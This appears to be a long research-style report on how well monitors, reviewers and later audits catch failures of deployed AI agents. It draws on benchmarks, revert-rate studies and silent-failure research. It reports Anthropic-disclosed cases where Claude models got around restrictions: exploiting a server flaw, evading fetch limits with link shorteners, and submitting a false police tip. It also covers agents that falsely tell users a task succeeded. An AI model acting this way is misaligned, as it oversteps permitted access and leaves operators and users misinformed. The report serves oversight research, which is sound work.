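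The new display also made reviewers who accepted a wrong answer more confident, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Many participants in the earlier study had accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst. Reviewers should therefore check the result against the request and the original source, not just follow the agent's steps.

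Hiding information that could influence the verdict may also help. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it. Grossman and Cormack warn that if reviewers know or can guess an earlier verdict, the resulting estimate may be wrong by any amount. A shop should therefore mix flagged and unflagged runs without telling reviewers which are which.

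Accountability may be another reason for spot-checks by people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions made more effort to verify them.

An operator can also measure the reviewers' accuracy, whatever the method. Adding runs with planted errors to their queue gives an estimate of *r*, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Adding runs known to be correct gives their false-alarm rate. METR did something similar when it had maintainers judge patches that their projects had already accepted.

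False alarms matter because most runs are correct. Suppose 2% of 1,000 runs are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors but also reject 5% of the correct runs. They will report 12 real errors and 49 false ones, for an apparent error rate of 6.1%, three times the true figure. A second, more careful review of those 61 runs could remove the false reports. Dividing the remaining 12 errors by the 60% detection rate then gives 20, the true number of wrong runs.

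## The case for auditing outcomes later

Some errors can be detected only from what happens afterwards. Suppose the agent refunds a customer for the right lamp, to the card she paid with, and nothing in her messages suggests that she has since closed the account. The trace is in order, the ledger contains the refund, and a clerk who read the run would approve it, but a week later her bank returns the money.

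Outcome audits use later events, such as a customer complaining or disputing a payment, or programmers reverting (undoing) a change because it broke something. These events can also expose mistakes in the other checks. If the agent's work, the test and the review all rest on the same misunderstanding of a request, the work will pass both checks, and the mistake will go unnoticed until the customer objects.

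### How an audit works

During each run, the harness logs every effect the agent claims to have had, in enough detail for an auditor to check it later. "Resolved the complaint" is too vague, but "Refunded $58 for the desk fan, order A-2014, after a complaint about a cracked lamp" gives the auditor details to compare. The entry also needs the transaction number and the run's identifier so that someone can trace a complaint in March to a run in January.

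The operator then chooses a waiting period, and the best guide to its length is how long past problems took to appear. If nine in ten past disputes arrived within 60 days, an audit at 60 days will miss about a tenth of the disputes that eventually come. The right period varies by effect, since a bank may return a failed payment within days, while a programming error can go unnoticed until someone uses the feature.

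When the period is over, auditors compare the claims with records that must come from a source other than the agent and its tools. In the misdirected refund, the claim would match the shop's ledger because the agent's own tool call created the entry. If the shop asks customers to send back damaged goods, the returns depot's records would be more useful, because they would show that the customer returned a lamp when the shop had refunded a fan.

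Auditors should check the agent's claims against the records to find claimed actions that never happened. They should also check the records for actions the agent never mentioned, such as changing the arrival date on a hotel booking.

Finally, the auditors trace each mismatch back to its run. They work out whether the agent, a tool, a person or a change in circumstances caused it, and look for other runs with the same cause. They can also check whether the monitor raised an alarm. The share of confirmed failures without an alarm is an estimate of the blind share, but only for the kinds of failure the audit can find.

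### Delay, missing reports and mixed causes

A later audit gives errors more time to accumulate. If a change to the agent's instructions causes five wrong refunds a week, and the audit waits eight weeks, the agent will have made 40 wrong refunds before the first results arrive. By then the operator may have switched to another model, in which case the results would describe an agent no longer in use.

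The delay before failures surface can also make an agent seem to be improving when it isn't, because recent failures have had less time to appear. In an invented example, an agent makes 100 mistakes every month, of which 50 surface in the same month, 30 in the next and 20 in the one after. An audit at the end of March would count 100 mistakes from January, 80 from February and 50 from March.

| Month of the runs | Actual mistakes | Surfaced by the end of March |
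|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 100 |
| February | 100 | 80 |
| March | 100 | 50 |

The last column counts only failures that have surfaced so far, so it can make the agent appear to have halved its errors. An auditor can correct for this by dividing each count by the share of failures expected to have surfaced, so March becomes 50 / 0.5 = 100. The correction works only if failures keep surfacing at the same pace as before, and it leaves out failures that never surface.

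An outcome can also have several possible causes. A customer may dispute a payment because the agent charged her twice, because the courier lost the parcel or because she forgot what she had bought. Tracing the run will often identify the cause in a single case. For a general trend, such as a rise in disputes, the operator can compare the agent's work with similar work that people did in the same weeks. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both, but the comparison can be misleading if people handle the harder cases.

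The hardest problem for later audits is harm that nobody reports. If the customer with the cracked lamp never notices the missing $6, an audit that relies on complaints will count the agent's run as a success.

### Estimating the failures nobody has found

Comparing the failures found by two separate methods can give an estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations similarly, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

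Suppose that complaints reveal 40 failures among a month's runs, an audit of the same runs finds 50, and 20 failures are in both groups. Complaints therefore revealed 20 of the 50 failures that the audit found, or 40%. If complaints reveal 40% of all failures, the 40 known from complaints imply a total of 100:

estimated total = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100.

Together, the two channels found 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 different failures, which leaves an estimated 30 that nobody has seen. With numbers this small, chance alone could move the estimated total by about 20 in either direction.

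The calculation assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that a failure that led to a complaint is as likely as any other to turn up in the audit. This is often untrue, because customers complain more about large losses and auditors tend to look harder at large payments. The next invented example has a true total of 100 failures, half involving large payments and half small ones.

| | Actual failures | Found by complaints | Found by audit | Found by both |
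|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large payments | 50 | 35 | 40 | 28 |
| Small payments | 50 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 50 | 29 |

The formula now gives 40 × 50 / 29, or about 69. The two channels have found 61 different failures, so the operator would expect 8 more when 39 actually remain. The estimate is too low when both channels tend to find the same failures and too high when they tend to find different ones.

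Estimating each group separately gives the right total, with 35 × 40 / 28 = 50 for large payments and 5 × 10 / 1 = 50 for small payments. But the estimate for small payments depends on a single shared case, and with two shared cases it would have been 25.

An operator can make the channels more independent by auditing runs chosen at random and not showing the auditors the complaints. If the auditors instead start from the complaints, every complaint will also be an audit finding, and the formula will put the number of undiscovered failures at zero. The estimate also excludes failures that neither channel can detect. For example, it would be the same if the month also contained 50 underpayments that were too small for customers to notice and absent from the records auditors consult.

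### What a revert rate can show

Software companies can conveniently measure outcomes because their systems already record when programmers undo an earlier change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to study a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-authored.

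The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the period. Other things at the company were changing too, so He et al. also compared each developer before and after they began using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use had not changed. The share did not rise in that comparison either. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated factor of 1.4, but all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

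If AI had started producing large amounts of code that visibly broke things, programmers would probably have reverted more of it, so the revert rate is useful evidence. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they do not rule out other harms, since a revert rate misses many defects, service incidents and maintenance problems.

The measure is also indirect, because it counts how many pull requests are reverts, not how many are later reverted. For a whole company the two are close, but growth lowers the measured share a little. If a company merges 1,000 changes in one month and 1,100 in the next, and 20 of the 1,100 revert changes from the first month, the measured share is 1.8% instead of 2%. For individual pull requests, the two are different things. After the company set its goal, AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts.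 That figure is about who or what wrote the reverts, so it doesn't show whose work they undid.

A revert also requires somebody to notice the error. The revert rate is 2% if 4% of changes are defective and programmers find and undo half of them, but it is also 2% if 8% are defective and they find and undo a quarter. At this company, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline across 224 organizations. In June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code were at 36% of the early 2024 rate for all code. Users and automated reviewers may still find errors that people no longer look for, but a steady revert rate is weaker evidence of code quality when fewer people are reading the code.

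Programmers often repair a faulty change instead of undoing it, and a repair does not count as a revert. At one company, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall. It is unclear whether the extra fixes addressed old defects or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, although the data did not show whether a fix concerned the same file.

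A company may revert a change for reasons other than an error, such as postponing a feature. To estimate a failure rate, an auditor therefore has to read samples of both reverted and unreverted changes.

### A false police tip and how it came to light

Late discovery does not mean that the trace was clean. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models that affected outside websites:

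- running commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw,
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website,
- getting around a token or fee to reach data, and
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal. In many of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which goes beyond an ordinary mistake. The cases are a good test of how long unwanted effects can go unnoticed.

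Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, which are a form of trace. According to a Korean summary, Park's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the review began in July with cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic then extended it to tests with deliberate access, and later to less serious behaviour and to its staff's own use of Claude. The evidence had been in the traces from the start, although Anthropic discovered it late. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error with a university's public tool, then used a flaw in the university's server to run a scientific calculation. Because of that error, even a status monitor might have flagged the run.

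Anthropic noticed the link-shortening behaviour internally before the operator of da.gd, a link-shortening service, also reported it. Both found the same type of behaviour, but this overlap is not a count of individual cases, so it cannot be used to estimate how many remain unseen.

News of the false police tip took much longer to reach the people it affected. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. It filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7. That was 81 days after the submission.

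The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam filter kept the tip from misleading an investigator, but it also removed the most likely source of a complaint. A two-channel estimate based on outside complaints would almost certainly have missed this case.

Anthropic probably found the tip through transcript review, since it found most of the cases that way. Fortune gives the dates of the submission and the notification but not of the discovery, so it is unclear how much of the 81 days passed before Anthropic found the problem. The trace is unlikely to look clean to every monitor. A status monitor might record only a successful submission, but a rule that flags any form sent to a real police website would flag this one whether or not the tip was true. The first step of an outcome audit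 requires a daily log of the forms that models send to outside websites. If Anthropic had kept one, the log for July 18 would have included this tip.

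## What agent benchmarks show about the share of clean-trace failures

Benchmarks are useful for measuring how often failures leave a clean trace, because researchers have the trace and know whether the run succeeded. But researchers usually sort failed runs by cause, which gives little indication of whether a monitor would raise an alarm. Suppose an agent searches for flights on the wrong date. The search tool returns an error if the agent enters 31 June, but returns a list of flights if it enters 13 June instead of 3 June. Many taxonomies would put both runs in the same category.

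*Aegis* (2025), a classification of 142 failed runs, labels the first subtask the agent did not complete and leaves out errors the agent corrected itself. This makes sense for finding the origin of a failure, but a status monitor could also raise an alarm at a corrected error. *UniACE* (2026) comes closer to sorting failures by visibility, because it separates timeouts, exceeded step limits and overlong contexts, which mostly produce explicit signals while the software runs, from decision-making failures. But the decision-making failures include invalid tool calls, which usually return an error too.

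Estimating a blind share from a taxonomy requires deciding, for each category, whether a specified monitor would have raised an alarm. This is easiest for a status monitor, because several taxonomies distinguish tool errors from other failures, while few include the information a pattern or content monitor would need.

### Failed runs in ThinkingBox-Bench

Microsoft also sorted the failed runs from its 507 ThinkingBox tasks, a set called ThinkingBox-Bench, and gave each run one main category.

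| Category | Average share of failed runs | What the trace contains |
|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | 77.5% | A tool error, failed precondition or unsuccessful lookup, with no effective recovery |
| Wrong state change | 12.1% | A successful change to the wrong record, with the wrong value or against policy |
| Response quality | 7.9% | An incomplete, contradictory or premature answer |
| Missing state change | 2.5% | Lookups only, although the task required a change |

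*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper on the same benchmark, covers 14 models and gives similar averages of 79.9%, 10.3%, 7.0% and 2.9%. In one of its full examples, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal system asks for permission to make changes. The agent tries to grant it, but the tool returns an error because the employee already has access. The agent still tells him that it has updated his access. This run counts as a tool-usage failure, and a status monitor could catch it.

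In another case, a customer asks an insurer for more time to pay. The agent looks up her history and finds two extensions in the past year, the maximum for her customer tier. It grants a third and closes the ticket. The run counts as a wrong state change, but every call succeeds, so the trace is clean for a status monitor. A content monitor could catch the error because the number of earlier extensions is in a tool result.

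Some of the 77.5% of failures that a status monitor might seem to catch may be lookups that failed without an error, so the share it misses could be well above 22.5%. The published shares do not separate empty lookups from explicit errors. In one run, an agent searched for a customer's support tickets by entering an email address in a field that holds numeric IDs, and the system returned an empty list as a normal result. The agent then tried the right ID. If it had given up, the run could have counted as a tool-usage failure even though a status monitor had nothing to flag.

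It could also be lower for a very sensitive monitor. Runs in the other three categories may contain errors that the agent recovered from, and a monitor that flags every error would flag those runs too.

The labelling rule also favours the tool-usage category. Li and colleagues check the categories in a fixed order, starting with tool usage, and assign the first that applies. If an agent abandons a minor lookup and later refunds the wrong order, the run counts as a tool-usage failure, even if the lookup had nothing to do with the refund.

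Another of their tests comes much closer to measuring a blind share. They checked 79,853 failed runs from 12 models for simple signs that the work was complete.

| Signs present in the failed run | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A proper final message | 84.9% |
| A proper final message and an attempt to change a record | 80.9% |
| Both of these, and no error in the last tool result | 67.2% |

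A monitor that raised an alarm whenever one of the three signs was missing would therefore miss 67.2% of failures. That is about three times the share of failures that fall outside the tool-usage category (about 22.5%), mainly because the monitor would not check for errors earlier in the run. Roughly 45% of all failures must therefore have had a tool problem and still ended normally, as when an agent fails to issue a refund and then successfully closes the ticket. This figure is approximate because Microsoft averaged its shares over models, while Li and colleagues pooled all runs. The test covers only failed runs, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

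The share of failures outside the tool-usage category varies widely with the kind of work. In a breakdown covering 15 models, it was 16% in travel tasks but 49% in car insurance, where agents more often made a valid change that policy did not allow.

ThinkingBox-Bench also misses almost all failures in which an agent makes the right change but tells the customer something false about it. In 477 of the 507 tasks, the test checks only the records, so the agent passes. Such a mistake is also unlikely to produce an error.

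These shares count minor and serious failures equally. In one failed run, the agent correctly told a customer the status of her complaint about a missing package but left the ticket "open" when policy required "hold". That failure counts as much as an unauthorised payment extension. Many failures were probably more serious than the ticket error, since 43.3% of failed runs left a record or change that should not have been there.

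### Errors in successful runs

Tool-call errors are a useful warning of failure only if they are rarer in successful runs than in failed ones. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 averaged 10.4 tool calls per run, 1.7 of which returned an error, and it passed two thirds of its runs. If all the errors had occurred in failed runs, those runs would have averaged about five errors each. Many successful runs probably contained errors too.

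*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence from coding agents that tried to fix problems in Python projects. The study examined hallucinated tool calls, in which the agent relies on something that does not exist, such as a missing file or a function that a module does not contain. It collected error messages from commands and the harness, and two researchers checked each case against the state of the files at that moment. Because the cases came from error messages, every hallucinated call in the study left one that a monitor could read.

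| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 3,560 | 838 |
| Runs with a hallucinated tool call | 46.6% | 32.3% |
| Average number of such calls in affected runs | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Average number of actions per run | 30 | 16 |
| Hallucinated calls per 100 actions | 8.2 | 6.2 |

A monitor that raised an alarm at the first hallucinated call would have a blind share of 53.4% and a false-alarm rate of 32.3%. For an agent that fails in 20% of its runs, the residual error rate would be

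0.20 × 0.534 / (0.20 × 0.534 + 0.80 × 0.677) = 16.5%.

The operator would have to handle alarms on 35% of runs, and the error rate among the remaining runs would fall only from 20% to 16.5%.

Much of the difference in hallucinated calls between failed and successful runs comes from run length. Failed runs had almost twice as many actions, so they had more chances to make a bad call. Per action, hallucinated calls were only about a third more common in failed runs. Differences in task difficulty do not fully explain the pattern, because it also held among problems that agents had both solved and failed to solve.

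Whether an agent recovers from an error may predict failure better than whether it makes one. Shan and colleagues followed 1,606 episodes that began with a hallucinated command. In 30.3% of them, the agent never retried the command correctly, continued for a median of 18 more steps and eventually failed. This doesn't settle the question, because 81% of all runs in the collection failed. Microsoft's tool-usage category also depends on whether the agent recovered, so it may separate failures from successes better than a count of errors. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same rule to successful runs.

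### Recoding other taxonomies

In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested systems of cooperating agents, using small models such as GPT-4o-mini, and classed about 75% of failures as silent and 25% as explicit. The silent failures were incomplete answers (47.6% of all failures) and wrong facts (27.7%). The explicit ones were mainly empty answers (16.0%), exceptions (6.4%) and timeouts (1.9%).

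A status monitor would probably miss more than the silent 75%, because an empty answer is obvious to a person but does not necessarily produce an error. If the monitor catches only exceptions and timeouts, it misses 92% of failures. Flagging empty answers as well would reduce that to about 76%.

The gap between 92% here and 22.5% in ThinkingBox-Bench comes partly from how the researchers label runs that contain both an error and a wrong answer. Ma and colleagues mostly classify runs by their final output, so if a search fails halfway through and the agent then gives a wrong fact, the run would probably count as a silent failure. ThinkingBox-Bench would count the same run as a tool-usage failure unless the agent had recovered. The tasks and models also differ, so neither figure can be used to correct the other.

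The labels are uncertain as well. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to classify failures. When they gave three other models only the final answer and the correct one, those models often disagreed about the type of failure. For example, when an agent said it couldn't answer because its tools lacked the necessary function, one model labeled this an empty answer and another labeled it a wrong fact.

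MAST, a taxonomy that researchers at UC Berkeley published in 2025, classifies failures in multi-agent systems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies it to agents that carry out investigations. Inter-agent misalignment, which includes drifting from the task, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification, accounts for 32.3% of failures. Disobeying the task's instructions accounts for 11.8%, wrongly approving a faulty output for 9.1% and stopping too early for 6.2%. Together these make up 59.4% of failures, and none of them has to involve a tool error. A pattern monitor might notice some agents that stop early or restart the conversation (2.2%), but to find the other failures, someone mostly has to compare the agent's words and actions with the task.

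The 59.4% is not a share of failed runs. Wrongly approving a faulty output makes up 9.1% of the total, but the same paper reports this mistake in well over half of failed runs for each of three models. It also reports how often the mistake occurred in successful runs.

| Model | Failed runs with a wrong approval | Successful runs with a wrong approval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
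| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

With Gemini-3-Flash, an alarm that detected every wrong approval would miss 34% of failures and have a false-alarm rate of 14%, much better than an alarm for hallucinated tool calls. A live monitor would do worse, because detecting a wrong approval requires establishing that the output was faulty, which is most of what the operator wants to find out.

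Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, in *TRACE*, analysed around 10,000 runs from four benchmarks and sorted failures by the ability the agent lacked, into action–plan, monitoring and outcome evaluation failures. An action–plan failure could be a malformed call, which returns an error, or a valid call at the wrong moment, which does not. A monitoring failure may involve ignoring an error message or a wrong value. Only outcome evaluation failures, such as believing that an unfinished task is complete, seem likely to leave a clean trace in most cases. Recoding the taxonomy to separate clean-trace failures from the rest would require labelling each run by whether a tool had returned an error.

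The table shows how each taxonomy translates into alarms from a status monitor, and what has to be true for the translation to hold.

| Source and category | Share | Alarm? | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, tool usage | 77.5% of failures | Yes | Each run contains an explicit error, not just an empty lookup |
| Microsoft, all other categories | 22.5% of failures | No | The monitor ignores errors from which the agent recovered |
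| Shan and colleagues, hallucinated tool call | 46.6% of failures | Yes | The monitor treats the harness's rejection messages as errors |
| Shan and colleagues, no hallucinated tool call | 53.4% of failures | No | The monitor ignores other errors, such as failing tests |
| Ma and colleagues, exceptions and timeouts | 8% of failures | Yes | The monitor covers every agent in the system |
| Ma and colleagues, empty answers | 16% of failures | No | The monitor has no rule for empty answers |
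| Ma and colleagues, incomplete or wrong answers and others | 76% of failures | No | No tool returned an error earlier in the run |
| MAST, the modes described above | 59.4% of the total | No | No tool error happened to accompany the mistake |
| Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, all categories | Unknown | Unclear | None would settle it without a separate label for errors |

Estimates of the share of failures that a status monitor misses therefore range from about a fifth to nine tenths. The low figure depends on the most generous assumption, that every tool-usage failure contains an explicit error. Li and colleagues' figure of 67.2% needs fewer assumptions because they checked every failed run for fixed signs instead of interpreting categories. But it applies to a monitor that looks mainly at how a run ends, so it isn't a general estimate of the share missed either.

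### Failed runs that report success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) classifies failed runs by what the agent told the user rather than by whether the trace contains an error. Advani collected 9,876 runs of eight models from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, and the agents failed in 1,730 of them. A program searched the agent's last message in each failed run for phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully" or "has been", and phrases that admit a problem or hand the customer over, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". A run with only the first kind counts as a false success, one with only the second kind as an honest failure, and one with both or neither as ambiguous.

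| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These shares imply that about one in ten of all airline and retail runs, including successful ones, ended with a false claim of success. Phrase matching is a crude way to label runs, but a person who read 100 of the runs it labelled false successes agreed with 92 of the labels. The ambiguous runs add more uncertainty. False successes made up 36% of failures across all three domains, but would make up 56% if every ambiguous run were also a false success.

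The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer can also check and change things, such as the settings on a phone. If an agent says it has fixed the connection, the customer can test it and reply that it still does not work. Advani presents this as a hypothesis, since the evidence comes from one domain with only 15 false successes. The figure may also be low because troubleshooting more often ends with the agent handing the customer to a person, which counts as honest under the phrases used for classification.

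Advani also looked at AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. When these agents finish, they write "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani did not have to interpret their wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs, 1,425 (75.8%) were false successes.

Advani's selection of runs raises the 75.8% figure. Advani used only the two agent designs that ever wrote "fail", because the other two always wrote "success" when they finished. This is reasonable, since we can't infer an agent's judgement from a status that never varies. But Advani also left out 1,042 runs in which the two chosen designs stopped without writing a status. Counting all of these as failures lowers the share of false successes to 49%. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the 75.8% is a poor guide to current agents.

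A false success is not the same as a failure with a clean trace. The examples below use a status monitor.

| | Agent reports success | Agent reports a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool error in the trace** | The access tool returns an error, and the agent says it has updated the employee's access | The booking service times out, and the agent apologises |
| **No tool error in the trace** | The insurer's agent grants a third extension against policy and says it is done | The agent wrongly concludes that a refund is not allowed and hands the customer to a person |

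Advani's figures combine the two cases on the left, where the agent reports success. The two at the bottom, where no tool returns an error, are the failures with a clean trace. The overlap is the most dangerous because neither the customer nor the operator gets a warning. Advani did not measure its size. To find out how many false successes a status monitor would flag, researchers would need to count the tool errors in those same runs.

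The distinction also affects which check would help. When a tool returns an error and the agent claims success, a simple rule can catch the contradiction. When the agent admits it gave up, the customer already knows the work is unfinished. Only failures in which no tool returns an error and the agent claims success need a more thorough check, and LLM judges do not reliably catch them.

### Whether failures become quieter as models improve

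Better models might make fewer tool errors, which would make clean-trace failures a larger share of those that remain. Showing the model each tool's parameters had a similar effect in Gurram's experiment. Li and colleagues' results can be used to compare models. The last two columns below are calculated from their averages.

| Model | Runs that failed | Failures outside tool usage | Such failures per 100 runs | Errors per 100 tool calls |
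|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 3.6% | 1.2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.6% | 10.4% | 3.6 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.7% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 18 |
| Kimi-K3 | 42.6% | 15.2% | 6.5 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.7% | 30.2% | 17.1 | 20 |
| o3-pro | 80.7% | 32.6% | 26.3 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.4% | 37.5% | 35.4 | 17 |

Stronger models did not make noticeably fewer errors per call than weaker ones, and a larger share of their failures fell in the tool-usage category. This may be because strong models rarely make a wrong change, so most of their failures are tasks where a tool blocked them and they found no way around it.

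The labelling rule could also produce the pattern. A thorough agent may try many lookups, and some will find nothing. If the run later fails for an unrelated reason, one abandoned lookup is enough to classify it as a tool-usage failure. If 90% of Claude Opus 5's successful runs also contained an abandoned lookup, the label would fit nearly every run, and the 3.6% would be almost useless for judging how quiet the model's failures are. The figures are therefore evidence against a simple trend towards quieter failures, but not strong evidence that failures are becoming more visible.

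The share of failures that are false successes has no obvious relation to model strength. In Advani's tau2-bench runs, it was 13% for GPT-5.2, 30 to 35% for two Claude models and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but often used that reasoning to explain why an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The AppWorld runs offer weak evidence for the original expectation. False successes made up 88% of the selected failures on the easiest tasks, 76% on tasks of medium difficulty and 70% on the hardest. If better models find hard tasks easier, a larger share of their failures might come with a claim of success. But these figures compare tasks rather than generations of models, and they exclude runs in which the agent never reported a status.

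The number of quiet failures can fall even if their share of all failures grows. An agent that fails in 40 of 100 runs, with a quarter of those failures quiet, produces 10 quiet failures. A better agent that fails in 10 of 100 runs, with half of those failures quiet, produces 5. The status monitor would miss fewer wrong results with the better agent, even though it would miss a larger share of the failures.

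## What software incident records show about silent failures

Agent benchmarks give widely varying estimates of how many failures a status monitor misses, and their tasks are artificial. Bug reports and incident records are a useful second source because they come from software that people depend on. Their main drawback is that they include only failures that a person or monitor detected.

### Failures in nine distributed systems

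The best measurement of silent failures comes from conventional software. *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) studied nine widely used systems that run across many computers, such as databases and file systems. It calls a failure silent if the system violates a guarantee to its users but keeps running without a crash, timeout, exception or error code, so a status monitor would miss it.

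The researchers took random samples of resolved bug tickets with a priority above "minor". After they removed tickets that did not describe real failures, such as problems found in internal testing, 747 remained, of which 268 (36%) described silent failures. The share ranged from 20% for MongoDB to 57% for ElasticSearch, and averaged 39% across the nine systems. The pooled 36% is lower than this average because the researchers kept sampling each system until they had enough silent cases, so systems with few silent failures contributed more tickets. The 39% is therefore a better guide to a typical system.

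MongoDB's low share may be partly due to its use of assertions, which are checks that report an error when a condition that should always hold does not. Developers usually turn assertions off in released software, but MongoDB has kept many on since 2014. This turns some silent failures into crashes, which annoy users but are easy to detect. Evidence from one system is not enough to prove that assertions lower the share of silent failures.

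Lou and colleagues then examined 109 of the silent failures in detail. Developers had rated 45% of them as "blocker" or "critical", the two highest priorities, compared with about 23% of all sampled failures. The way the researchers chose these cases may explain some of this difference, because they preferred tickets with plenty of information and discussion, which serious problems tend to attract.

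One of the blockers occurred in ZooKeeper, a service that helps programs keep track of each other. A program can show that it is running by creating an "ephemeral node", a small record that ZooKeeper is supposed to delete when the program's connection ends. One program crashed but its record remained. Other programs looked up the record, got a normal reply and kept trying to connect to a program that no longer existed. ZooKeeper had deleted the old records while closing the connection, but a late request created a new one before the connection had fully closed.

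ZooKeeper has violated the same guarantee for other reasons. In one case, records stayed in place after a server's clock changed unexpectedly, and the bug went unnoticed for six years. In 73% of the 109 cases, at least one existing test covered the behaviour that failed, but usually under different conditions, which helps explain why tests did not prevent these failures.

A check can also run too early to catch a failure. In 40% of the cases, the system met its guarantee at first and violated it later. One file system correctly stored copies of some data on separate racks of machines, but after several machines failed, all the copies ended up on the same rack. A check run when the data was first stored would have passed.

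In the 34 cases where users explained how they discovered the problem, they had always noticed an indirect sign. About a third saw errors in other requests, and the rest saw something odd in logs, files or the performance of other tasks. One user of the Cassandra database found deletion markers in data from which nothing had been deleted. The user stopped a migration in time and admitted to being lucky. Failures with no such side effects are probably underrepresented in the tickets.

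### Turning tests into live checks

After a silent failure, developers usually add a test that reproduces it. Lou and colleagues built Oathkeeper, a tool that uses these tests to find rules it can check while the system is running.

1. Oathkeeper runs the test on the repaired version of the system and on the faulty one, recording operations and changes of state.
2. It looks for rules that hold in the repaired version, using 18 templates such as "every A is followed by B".
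3. It keeps only the rules that the faulty version breaks.
4. It runs the system's other tests and drops any rule that fails in one of them.
5. It checks the remaining rules on the live system.

In a simplified example, the repaired version opens a connection, creates a node, closes the connection and clears its nodes. The faulty version leaves out the last step.

| Possible rule | Repaired version | Faulty version | Outcome |
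|---|---|---|---|
| Every opened connection later closes | Holds | Holds | Dropped, because it does not reveal the fault |
| Every created node is later cleared | Holds | Broken | Dropped, because another test creates a permanent node |
| Every closed connection has its nodes cleared | Holds | Broken | Kept |

The last rule does not mention the cause of the original failure, so it can also detect when a different bug violates the same guarantee.

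Oathkeeper produced 1,644 rules from 26 old failures in three systems. The researchers then reproduced seven failures that had appeared 9 to 34 months later and had different causes, and Oathkeeper detected six. It missed one in which ZooKeeper notified a program that an item had been created when it should have reported a change to the item's data. The checks slowed the systems by an average of 1.27%. Between 4% and 12% of the rules activated under normal workloads raised false alarms, depending on the system, but only 11% of the ZooKeeper rules were activated.

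The researchers chose later failures that were related to the old ones, so six out of seven is a good result but not a general detection rate. A newer tool, T2C, depends less on past failures. It turns existing tests into live checks by analysing the tests' code and what happens when they run. In *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures*, Lou, Parikesit and colleagues (2025) reproduced 20 real silent failures from four large systems, and T2C's checks detected 15 of them.

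### A deployed agent that reported an imaginary crisis

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) contains the most detailed incident record for a deployed agent. It covers eight weeks of operation of a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and messages its owner over WhatsApp and Discord. Wu documented 22 incidents, which went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

In one incident, a nightly job used a language model to find connections across about 290 notes. A malformed character cut off one request, and the service rejected it with an error. A script then wrote the error messages to the same output as its results, so the next step treated them as material from the notes. The model looked for a theme in the messages and wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The assistant sent this analysis to its owner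 in a routine digest. The most important repair changed a few characters to send the script's diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

This trace contained a rejected request that a status monitor could have flagged, so it was not clean. Wu counts a failure as silent if no error signal reaches a person in a form they can act on, so the 22 incidents include some in which there was an error signal but nobody saw it.

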